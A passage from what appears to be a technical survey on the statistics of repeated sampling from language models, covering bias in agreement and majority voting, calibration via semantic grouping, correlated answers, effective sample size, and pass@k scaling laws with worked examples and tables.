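Agreement overestimates π on average at any finite n, unless π is 1. Agreement is the highest frequency in the sample, so it is never lower than the frequency of the model's most likely answer, which averages π, and it is higher whenever another answer appears more often by chance. For example, if a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, eight samples will often split 5 to 3 or 6 to 2, and agreement is always the larger share. Its expected value is 0.64, while π is 0.5.

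| Answer probabilities | π | Expected agreement, n = 2 | Expected agreement, n = 8 | Expected pairwise agreement, any n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The bias is largest when the leading answers are close in probability, and in that case it shrinks slowly as samples are added. With two equally likely answers, expected agreement is still 0.57 at 32 samples and 0.54 at 100. When one answer dominates, the bias is negligible by eight samples.

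*Pairwise agreement*, the fraction of pairs of samples that give the same answer, avoids this bias. Two independent samples both give answer a with probability q(a)², so they match with probability Σq(a)², summed over all answers. The fraction of matching pairs is therefore an unbiased estimate of this probability, even though the pairs overlap. On the brick question, 11 of the 28 pairs match (ten pairs of 1.5 and one pair of 2), so pairwise agreement is 0.39.

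Pairwise agreement is an unbiased estimator of the matching probability, the chance that two sampled answers agree, but that probability does not determine π. Khanbayov and Kurban show that it lies between π² and π, so a matching probability of 0.5 is compatible with any π from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Average pairwise agreement equals average accuracy if answers that the model gives with probability q are correct a fraction q of the time. Each such answer contributes q × q to expected accuracy, and these contributions sum to Σq², the probability that two samples match. In the ten-question example, average accuracy is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82, and average pairwise agreement is also 0.82. If the common answer were correct on only five of the ten questions, accuracy would fall to 0.5 but pairwise agreement would remain 0.82.

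*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proved the corresponding result for classifiers trained several times with different randomness. If the ensemble is calibrated class by class, the average rate at which two of its members disagree equals their average error rate. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) gives a version of the calibration condition that pools all classes, which is closer to the case of open-ended answers. Both results concern averages, so disagreement on an individual input can be well above or below the error. The error can be estimated this way without labels, but checking that the model is calibrated requires them.

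Some models seem to come close to meeting the condition. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, are well calibrated when researchers count sampled answers by meaning. The paper links this to the training objective. Roughly, a model that systematically gave some kind of answer too much probability could reduce its training loss by correcting this. That gives some reason to trust a base model's answer frequencies on text like its training data, and much less reason to trust them after training that rewards something else.

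### When agreement certifies an answer

A model's samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if its errors concentrate on that answer. Khanbayov and Kurban turn this observation into a threshold. They call the errors on a question diffuse at level L if the most common wrong answer accounts for at most 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. At L = 1 the errors may all be the same answer, while at L = 2 no wrong answer makes up more than half of them.

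The total probability of being wrong is at most 1, so the most common wrong answer has a probability of at most 1/L. The modal answer must therefore be correct when its probability π is above 1/L.

The three invented questions show how this works if their eight-sample frequencies stand in for the model's true probabilities:

| Question | π | Largest valid L | Threshold 1/L | Certified? | Modal answer correct? |
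|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Brick | 0.625 | 1.2 | 0.83 | no | no |
| Round table | 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.40 | no | yes |

On the round-table question, the modal answer is correct but π just misses the threshold. The condition is sufficient, not necessary.

Computing L requires knowing the correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on questions with known answers and applying the resulting threshold to others. The threshold transfers only if errors on the new questions are at least as diffuse as on the old ones, and a typical value of L isn't enough to set it. On the chart questions where the modal answer was wrong, they report a median L between 1.33 and 1.50 depending on the model, which corresponds to thresholds between 0.67 and 0.75. The paper's discussion of limitations still describes L as unmeasured. Half of those chart questions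 have an L below the median, so a wrong answer could exceed the threshold on some of them. A single question with L = 1 raises the safe threshold for the whole set to 1, so no level of agreement can certify an answer as correct.

L can also change with the protocol. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that turning on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to match. This suggests that a threshold measured with reasoning off would be too low with reasoning on.

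Small samples cause a further problem, because the threshold applies to π but the evaluator sees only the agreement in the sample. Suppose a model never gives the correct answer and splits evenly between two wrong ones. Then L = 2 and π equals the threshold, 1/L = 0.5, so the rule correctly certifies nothing. But with eight samples, the observed agreement exceeds 0.5 unless the split is 4 to 4, which happens 27% of the time. An evaluator who compared the observed agreement with the threshold would certify a wrong answer the other 73% of the time. A safer procedure would certify an answer only if a lower confidence limit for π exceeded 1/L.

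Agreement can still help rank questions by how likely their modal answers are to be correct, even when it can't guarantee that any of them is. We can measure how well it separates correct from wrong modal answers by the probability that a random question with a correct modal answer has a higher π than a random question with a wrong one. This probability is 0.5 if agreement and correctness are unrelated. Khanbayov and Kurban note that agreement could mathematically be close to 1 on a set of questions whose modal answers are almost always wrong.

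### Why majority voting converges so quickly

Majority voting makes an error only in the sense of returning something other than the model's most likely answer, and the probability of that falls exponentially with n. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a compact proof. Let Δ be the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. To compare the most likely answer with one rival, score each sample +1 if it gives the most likely answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score is expected to be at least Δ, and the rival can tie or win only if it comes out at 0 or below. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2). If M answers are possible, there are M − 1 rivals, and the union bound gives

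P(the vote misses the most likely answer) ≤ (M − 1) exp(−nΔ²/2)

As the number of samples grows, voting becomes almost certain to return the model's most likely answer, at a rate that does not depend on whether that answer is correct.

Suppose the model's true probabilities on the brick question are 5/8 for the wrong answer 1.5, 2/8 for the correct answer 2 and 1/8 for 1. One sample is correct 25% of the time. The gap between the two most likely answers is 3/8, so by the bound a vote over 64 samples is correct at most 2.2% of the time, and a vote over 100 at most 0.2%. The chance that at least one of the 64 samples is correct is almost 1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the general case, in which the most likely answer is wrong but the correct one is possible. As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy then goes to 0 while pass@k goes to 1. Over a whole benchmark, voting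 accuracy converges to the fraction of questions whose most likely answer is correct. If the frequencies in the three invented questions are the model's true probabilities, that fraction is 2/3, compared with an average single-sample accuracy of 11/24.

When there are only two possible answers, the outcome of voting depends on whether p is above one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) connects this case to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large committee converges on the truth if each juror is right more than half the time and on the wrong verdict if each is right less than half the time. With more than two answers, voting can succeed even when p is below one half, as on the round-table question.

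The speed depends heavily on the gap, Δ. On the round-table question, where Δ is 1/8, the bound guarantees a 98% chance of returning the most likely answer with 640 samples. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove a sharper bound in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. It divides the exponent by the combined probability of the top two answers, which reduces the requirement to 400 samples.

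Some growth in the number of samples is unavoidable as the gap Δ narrows. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) constructs cases in which voting with fewer than 1/Δ² samples fails with a probability that does not shrink as the gap narrows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *BARS* that, even with adaptive stopping, any rule that certifies the likelier of two answers with failure probability δ needs, on average, a number of samples proportional to ln(1/δ)/Δ².

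*BARS* is a sampling rule that stops early when the gap looks wide and refuses to answer when its remaining budget looks too small to identify the leading answer. Refusing can protect a user from a near-tie, but Liu and colleagues state that the rule would identify a wrong majority with the same confidence as a correct one.

For numerical answers, an evaluator may take the median of the samples instead of a vote. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that the median of n samples converges to the median of the model's answer distribution, with an error proportional to 1/√n. If the model's median is outside the tolerance around the correct answer, taking more samples will not correct it.

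### Grouping free text by meaning

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy with multiple-choice letters or final numbers. In free text, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" are different strings with the same meaning, and counting them separately would understate how often the model's answers agree.

The effect can change the result of a vote. Suppose a model expresses the correct answer in three wordings, each with probability 0.2, and gives a wrong answer in one wording with probability 0.4. A vote over strings tends to pick the wrong answer. Grouping the strings by meaning gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, so a vote over meanings tends to pick it instead. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes the general point that grouping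 can raise the correct answer's probability above one half when no single wording reaches that level.

Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, to sort up to 50 responses per question into classes, one for each distinct answer. They take the frequency of each class as the confidence in its answer. Grouping requires no reference answers, but the researchers use them to check whether the confidence is calibrated. To measure *expected calibration error*, they divide answers into ten bins by confidence and find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. They call the whole procedure Sem-ECE.

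They compare two ways of computing the confidence. The same-sample version is ordinary agreement, so it has the same upward bias. The held-out version picks the most common answer in one set of samples and measures that answer's frequency in a second set. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, just as fresh samples do for questions selected by their match rate. But it underestimates π on average, because the first set sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one.

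Suppose the model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so that π is 0.6. Agreement among five samples averages 0.70. Taking the most common answer in those five and measuring its frequency in five more samples gives an average of 0.54. The held-out estimate is closer to π in this example, but it uses ten samples. Agreement among all ten would average 0.65, which is even closer.

Wang and colleagues prove that both versions converge to π as the samples increase, and that the calibration error computed from either one converges to the same limit. Convergence is exponentially fast when the gap between the top two answers is wide, and the bias is of order 1/√n when the gap is narrow. The proof guarantees that enough sampling will reveal how well calibrated agreement is, but not that agreement is well calibrated, and the paper describes π as "an agreement quantity, not a correctness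 quantity". The proof also treats the grouping of answers as fixed, so if the language model merges two different answers, agreement will be too high however many samples the evaluator draws.

A second result is that, on questions with a narrow gap where the model's agreement exceeds its accuracy, the held-out version gives a lower calibration error than ordinary agreement. This is partly automatic, since lowering an overconfident estimate brings it closer to the accuracy. Wang and colleagues work out when the lower error is also more accurate, meaning closer to the value that both versions would reach with unlimited samples. With 50 samples, this is true only for gaps below about 0.09. For somewhat wider gaps, the held-out version still gives a lower error, but ordinary agreement is closer to that value.

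In tests of five commercial models on three sets of open-ended questions, the held-out version gave the lower calibration error in all 15 combinations, usually by one or two percentage points. The errors were much larger than that difference. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 0.835 and an accuracy of 48.2%. Its calibration error was about 0.35 with either version, compared with 0.20 for the confidence the model stated in words.

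## Theory of correlated answers

The binomial formulas for the match rate assume that answers to one question are independent. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) makes this assumption in its usual form, that calls made in fresh context windows are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Even independent draws produce correlation across questions, because some questions are easier for the model than others. Much of the high correlation that several papers report is of this kind, and that part is consistent with the assumption.

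Correlation across questions does not worsen the estimate for a single question. With the question fixed, the match rate still has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, and it converges to p. If the answers are still dependent with the question fixed, the match rate can converge to a value other than p, and collecting more answers will not correct the error.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

If we pick a question at random from a benchmark and sample one answer, the chance that it is correct, μ, is the average of the per-question accuracy p over the questions. The answer's score is 0 or 1, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). Some of this variance comes from the choice of question and the rest from the randomness in sampling the answer.

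Writing E for an average over questions, the variance of p between questions is Var(p) = E[p²] − μ². On a question with success probability p, the draw itself has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this is E[p(1 − p)] = μ − E[p²]. Adding the two cancels E[p²] and leaves μ − μ²:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Now sample two independent answers to the random question. Both are correct with probability E[p²], so the covariance of their scores is E[p²] − μ², which is Var(p). Dividing by the variance of a single score gives their correlation:

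ρ = Var(p)/(μ(1 − μ))

So ρ, which statisticians call the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. A mean accuracy of 0.8 is compatible with any ρ from 0 to 1:

| Success probabilities | Var(p) | E[p(1 − p)] | ρ | Two answers: both right / one right / both wrong | Accuracy of a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.64 / 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.896 |
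| 1 on half, 0.6 on half | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 / 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.824 |
| 1 on 80%, 0 on 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 / 0 / 0.20 | 0.800 |

When every question has p = 0.8, knowing that one answer to a question was right doesn't help predict whether the next will be. If the model is instead always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, answers to the same question are perfectly correlated, because the first determines whether all the others are right. Yet p is then as easy to estimate as it could be, since a single graded answer reveals it exactly.

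### Two graded answers per question

With one answer per question, all three benchmarks in the table look the same. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) works out how much a second graded answer adds for yes/no decisions, where a majority vote is right exactly when most of the answers are right. The fraction of correct answers estimates μ, and the fraction of questions with both answers correct estimates E[p²]. Together these give estimates of Var(p) and ρ. Two answers per question are enough to measure the spread of p well over thousands of questions, though they reveal little about p on any one question.

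Liu uses the spread to decide whether voting is worth paying for. A majority of three is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³, which averages 3E[p²] − 2E[p³] over the benchmark. Two answers per question don't reveal E[p³], but they limit it. For any number b, the product (1 − p)(p − b)² is never negative, because p is at most 1. Let d stand for E[p(1 − p)], which is half the rate at which two answers differ in correctness. Expanding the product, averaging it over questions and setting b = d/(1 − μ) gives the largest possible E[p³], and therefore the smallest possible gain from a vote of three over a single answer:

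gain ≥ d × (2d/(1 − μ) − 1)

Since d = (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ), the bracket equals 2μ(1 − ρ) − 1. If μ is above one half, three votes are therefore sure to beat one exactly when

ρ < 1 − 1/(2μ)

At μ = 0.8 the threshold is 0.375. In raw counts, questions with exactly one correct answer out of two must be more than twice as common as questions with none.

The guarantee can't be improved without more information. On the benchmark with p = 1 for half the questions and 0.6 for the other half, ρ is 0.25 and voting adds only the guaranteed minimum of 2.4 percentage points. On the most favourable benchmark with the same μ and ρ, it would add 8.4 points. Above the threshold, voting may help or hurt. At μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the accuracy of three votes could be anywhere from 0.784 to 0.864.

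Even when three votes are guaranteed to raise accuracy, a larger number can reduce it below that of a single answer. Suppose p is about 0.93 on 69% of the questions and just below 0.5 on the other 31%. Then μ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.25 again, and three votes raise accuracy to about 0.84. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls to 0.69, because voting converges to the more likely answer and the model gets every question in the second group wrong. Liu proves sharp bounds for this limit too. With these values of μ and ρ, it can be anywhere between 0.69 and 1, so two answers per question don't predict accuracy well when the number of votes is very large.

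Estimates of μ and E[p²] are noisy, so Liu computes a joint confidence region for them and takes the worst case inside it. In one test, Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions from Quora had the same meaning. A single answer was right 65.5% of the time, and ρ was 0.17, below the threshold of 0.24. From 6,144 pairs of answers, the method guaranteed a gain of at least 0.70 percentage points. When Liu collected a third answer for 1,024 of those pairs, the observed gain was 3.2 points.

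In a second test, Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question, with a new prompt wording drawn for each call. The guaranteed gain from voting was 0.72 points, and the observed gain was 4.7. The vote was right 81.2% of the time, but a single answer to one plain prompt was right 84.3% of the time on the same questions. The bound compares voting with a single answer under the same protocol, so a different protocol may be more accurate than either.

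Two answers per question can also show that voting is not worth the money, because the gain in accuracy from three votes is never more than d. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2, two answers differed in correctness on 0.6% of questions, so three votes could add less than half a percentage point, even after allowing for sampling error.

### Effective sample size

Suppose n scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Their sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², so their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance:

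n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of independent answers approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, eight answers are equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones, and sampling more answers can't raise that number above 4.

The meaning of the effective sample size, n_eff, depends on how ρ was measured. If ρ was measured across questions, σ² is μ(1 − μ), the variance of a score on a randomly chosen question. In that case, n_eff describes how well n answers to one random question estimate the benchmark mean μ. It has a limit as n grows because all the answers still come from one question. It does not describe how well the evaluator knows p, the model's accuracy on that question. The variance of an estimate of p is p(1 − p)/n, so eight answers count as eight. For example, if the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong, n_eff is 1 for any n, although the evaluator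 knows p perfectly.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show what happens when an analyst ignores this distinction. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gives a confidence interval that is wrong for either of the things a reader might want to know:

- If the target is accuracy on new problems of the same kind, the interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4ρ).
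- If the target is the average p on these 99 problems, differences between them are not a source of error. The right variance is E[p(1 − p)]/495, not μ(1 − μ)/495, so the interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.75, both factors equal 2. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744 and median error factors of 2.05 and 1.96.

The same quantities determine how to split a budget between questions and repeated answers when estimating accuracy on new questions. With R answers to each of N questions, the variance of the average score is (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/R)/N. If adding a verified question costs as much as C answers, the R that minimizes this variance for a fixed budget is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 6 when ρ = 0.75 and C = 100. If adding questions costs nothing, one answer to each is best.

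Differences in propensity between items are enough to make repeated ratings correlated, even if the ratings of each item are independent draws around a stable propensity. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to grade the same answers ten times each, and calculated that ten ratings carry the information of between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. They present this as evidence against independent draws around a stable propensity for each item, but the statistical model they then fit assumes such draws, with a propensity that varies between items. Their figures apply to a grader's average error rates over many items, and don't measure how much more ten ratings reveal than one about how the grader treats a particular item.

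The correlation matters when there are no human labels to check the grader against, because a grader that accepts a wrong answer ten times out of ten produces the same record as one that accepts a right answer every time. Zhang and Martinez found that a standard method that assumes equal propensities treats this unanimity as a sign of accuracy. The method underestimated the graders' total error rate in all 42 settings in their study.

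Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two kinds of correlation separately. Teams of identical copies of each of 15 models estimated quantities of widely varying size. Over all questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. After subtracting the average error for that question and run, the correlation was between −0.010 and 0.032, about what independent draws would give. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model, because averaging removes the scatter around the model's typical answer but leaves the error in that typical answer.

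### When answers to one question share a cause

Answers are dependent given the question if a random factor S, such as the state of a server or the wording of the prompt, affects a whole batch at once. Suppose the answers are independent given S and each is correct with probability p(S), and let p be the average of p(S) over the possible values of S. As the batch grows, its match rate converges to p(S), which generally differs from p. The match rate is still an unbiased estimate of p, because it would average p over many batches with fresh values of S.

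The variance follows from the same algebra as before. If γ = Var(p(S))/(p(1 − p)) is the correlation between two answers to this one question, then

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)γ)/n

As n grows, this variance approaches γp(1 − p) instead of 0. The effective sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), and now it does describe how well the evaluator knows p on a single question. Aksu, who derives this limit for voting, gives the example of γ = 0.1, where a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones. The model is quite general because, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any infinite sequence of answers whose order doesn't matter behaves as if such an S existed. It excludes cases in which earlier answers influence later ones, since order matters there.

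The two formulas match because, in data pooled over a benchmark, the question serves as S. Pooled data therefore can't separate the two kinds of correlation. Liu demonstrates this with a deliberately faulty cache that returned each of three fresh answers three times, giving nine answers per question. The first two answers to every question matched, just as they would on a benchmark of questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The two-answer method therefore predicted that voting would not change accuracy, but on the 128 test problems the accuracy of larger votes differed from the prediction by up to 0.78 percentage points.

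Collecting more answers in the same batch does not reveal the problem either. Given S, the answers are an ordinary binomial sample, so any confidence interval will shrink around p(S). The evaluator has to let S change, for instance by repeating the experiment on another day or server, and then check whether the variance of match rates between batches exceeds p(1 − p)/n. Fortuna and Bertalanič had data of this kind because some of their runs used an older version of the prompt. Teammates' errors correlated at up to 0.65 when measured against the question's average over all runs, but the correlation nearly disappeared when errors were measured within each run.

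### Sources of dependence

One answer can affect another most directly by appearing in its prompt. This happens when an evaluator asks repeatedly in one conversation, or uses a chat product whose memory feature carries notes from earlier conversations into new ones. *B-score* (2025) measures this effect by subtracting an answer's frequency in one long conversation, where the model can see its previous answers, from its frequency in 30 separate conversations. A large positive difference means that the model gives the answer often in separate conversations but less often when it can see its previous answers. The frequency in the long conversation then does not estimate the probability that the model gives that answer in a new conversation.

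Asking for several answers at once also makes them dependent on each other. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina et al., 2025) compared separate sampling with two methods that produce many answers in one context, and found that the shared context made the wording of the answers more varied. The variety is useful for brainstorming, but the share of correct answers becomes a poor estimate of p because each answer partly depends on the earlier ones.

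Earlier conversation can also change p itself. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on the final step of 48 tasks, both after the full dialogue and with a fresh prefix in its place. In 34 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded only with the fresh prefix, and in 5 it succeeded only with the full dialogue.

The software that runs the model can also correlate answers. A cache that stores complete replies is the extreme case, with γ = 1. Random seeds can have the same effect. According to the documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the seed is 0 by default, so separate runs can give the same results even at temperatures above 0. An evaluator who restarts the program for each of eight answers may therefore get the same answer every time. Drawing all eight within a single run avoids this, because the random number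 generator advances between draws.

Servers also process requests from many users together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests processed together can change a model's output even at temperature 0. Answers requested at the same moment may share these conditions, but the resulting dependence is probably weak at higher temperatures because each answer still gets its own random draws. Changes to a commercial service during an experiment could matter more. Zhou and colleagues name caching and such changes as violations of their independence assumption, and they could not rule out either because the companies processed their requests in an unknown order.

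### One fixed wording

The wording of the question is the easiest shared cause to overlook, because holding it fixed looks like good experimental practice. Suppose a model's success probability on a question is 1.0 under one wording and 0.4 under another, and half of its users choose each. Its average accuracy across users is 0.7. An evaluator who samples only the easier wording will see only correct answers, and one who samples only the harder wording will see the match rate converge to 0.4. Taking more samples under the same wording will not correct either estimate.

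Both estimates are correct for a protocol that includes the wording. The error is to take either one for the model's accuracy on the underlying question. If the evaluator chooses a wording by tossing a coin once, γ is 0.09/0.21, or 3/7. Eight answers then count as exactly two, and an unlimited number as 2.3. Tossing the coin again before every answer makes the draws independent, each with success probability 0.7:

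| Choice of wording | Standard error, 8 answers | Standard error, unlimited answers | At least one of 5 correct | All 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss for all answers | 0.32 | 0.30 | 96.1% | 50.5% |
| A new toss for each answer | 0.16 | 0 | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Asking four times under each wording lowers the standard error further, to 0.12, because the number of times each wording comes up no longer varies at random.

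Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found the same pattern in real models. They gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right. Spreading five attempts over five wordings instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Pass@k measured on a single wording therefore tends to understate how often a model succeeds for someone who rephrases and tries again, and the matching all-correct score overstates its consistency.

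The effect can be large. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the question was worded the same way and 17.2% of the time when it was worded differently. Pooled over questions, these rates imply a γ of about 1 − 6.6/17.2 = 0.62. Even unlimited answers to one wording would then estimate accuracy averaged over wordings only about as precisely as 1.6 answers, each to a freshly chosen wording. That average gives equal weight to paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini. Human checkers agreed with 97% to 98% of the verdicts on whether a paraphrase kept the meaning, but how often real users would choose each phrasing is unknown.

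## Measurements from sampling the same questions many times

How p varies from question to question affects how fast pass@k rises, whether voting helps, and how many questions a benchmark needs. Evaluators can measure that variation directly by drawing hundreds or thousands of answers to each question.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 independent answers to each problem from two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used 128 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 128 from MATH, which is harder. They also used 130 theorems to prove in the formal language Lean and 140 programming problems from CodeContests. The temperature was 0.5 for the proofs and 0.6 for everything else.

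With 10,000 samples, the standard error of a match rate is at most half a percentage point. On GSM8K, the 8B model's match rate was above 75% on 84 of the 128 problems, between 25% and 75% on 29, between 10% and 25% on ten, and at most 10% on the other five.

These rare successes matter when someone can recognise a correct answer. On MATH, the 8B model's pass@100 was 82.9% and its pass@10,000 was 98.4%, or all but two of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting answers by majority vote and by two rules that use a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. This is expected for voting, since a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples is never the most likely one.

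Smaller models showed even larger jumps. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain probably comes from lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers and the grader checked only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found it valid in over 90% of them, but those answers came from the 8B Llama model on GSM8K. A test suite or a proof checker is harder to pass by guessing. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

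### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues noticed that many of their curves followed a simple formula, with constants a and b that depend on the model and benchmark:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b)

When pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k. The fit was poor for some curves, most clearly on the Lean proofs. A power law is surprising here because the chance that k attempts all fail on any one problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

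Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the explanation in the problems with very small p. After k attempts, most of the problems that remain unsolved have a p of about 1/k or less, so the curve at large k depends on how many such problems there are. Suppose that near zero the density of p across problems behaves like C p^(b−1). For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and averaging over problems gives

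1 − pass@k ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a constant. The last step substitutes z = kp, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k implies that the density of p has this form near zero. In Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on MATH, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially while the average over problems followed a power law.

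For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts. If p is 0.5 on every problem, the average accuracy is the same, but only 0.1% of problems remain unsolved after ten attempts. A smaller b means there are more problems the model almost never solves. Halving the unsolved share takes about twice as many attempts when b = 1 and sixteen times as many when b = 1/4.

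On a real benchmark, the unsolved share can't follow the power law forever. Eventually only the hardest problem is left, and the share then falls exponentially, or stops falling if the model has no chance of solving that problem.

### Predicting success after many attempts

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with measuring pass@k for small k, fitting a power law and extrapolating. The estimates for different k come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some are much noisier than others. A line fitted at small k can also miss the true power law altogether.

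Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 90% of questions, while the other 10% are harder, with many more values of p near zero (b = 1/4). The easier questions largely determine the curve at first, so fitting the formula to pass@1 and pass@10 gives a prediction that 0.09% of questions will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true share is 0.9%, almost all of it from the harder group.

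Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a beta distribution across questions. They choose the two parameters that make the observed counts of successes most probable, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. This *beta-binomial* model can handle questions the language model never solved, because it allows for counts of zero. In tests against estimates from 10,000 samples per problem, its predictions were at least as good as those of earlier methods. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) extends the idea by predicting each question's average success separately and using the beta distribution for the remaining variation.

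Extra samples are most useful on hard questions. For a simple estimator of pass@k, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best number of samples for a question with accuracy p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To predict pass@1,000, an evaluator should therefore sample most from questions with p near 0.0005. Since p is unknown, their procedure gives the next sample to the question that looks hardest so far. In simulations, this helped most when a few very hard questions were mixed with many easy ones, but the researchers couldn't isolate its benefit on their real data.

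No fit can show whether a question with no successes has a tiny p or a p of exactly zero. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* described a direct attempt to find out, using a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Epoch AI picked ten at random from the problems GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs, then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them. For any one problem, 100 new failures rule out only a p above about 3%.

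On easier contest problems, rated 6 to 7 on a difficulty scale, GPT-5 averaged over 67% and solved every problem at least once in four samples, according to Epoch AI's *Math competitions*. It could solve all of these problems, but not reliably. More attempts would fix such failures, given some way to recognise a correct answer, but they did not help with the ten FrontierMath problems.

### Separating sampling noise from question noise

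Most benchmark users want to know whether one model is better than another, and repeated sampling can help a great deal. Wang measured how much it helps, using millions of graded answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models. The benchmarks include HumanEval (the 164 programming problems written for Codex), MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and SWE-bench Verified (500 software issues). Each model had around 1,000 answers per question for MATH500, but only one in the public SWE-bench results.

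Wang applies the variance decomposition for a single score to the difference between two models' scores on the same question. If the models' success probabilities on a question are p_A and p_B, *question noise* is the variance of p_A − p_B across questions, which arises because the test uses a particular set of questions. *Sampling noise*, which Wang calls prediction noise, is the average of p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) across questions. Averaging many answers per question reduces the sampling noise but not the question noise.

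Comparing the models question by question, known as a *paired* comparison, reduces question noise because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval, Wang gives these figures:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
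| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |
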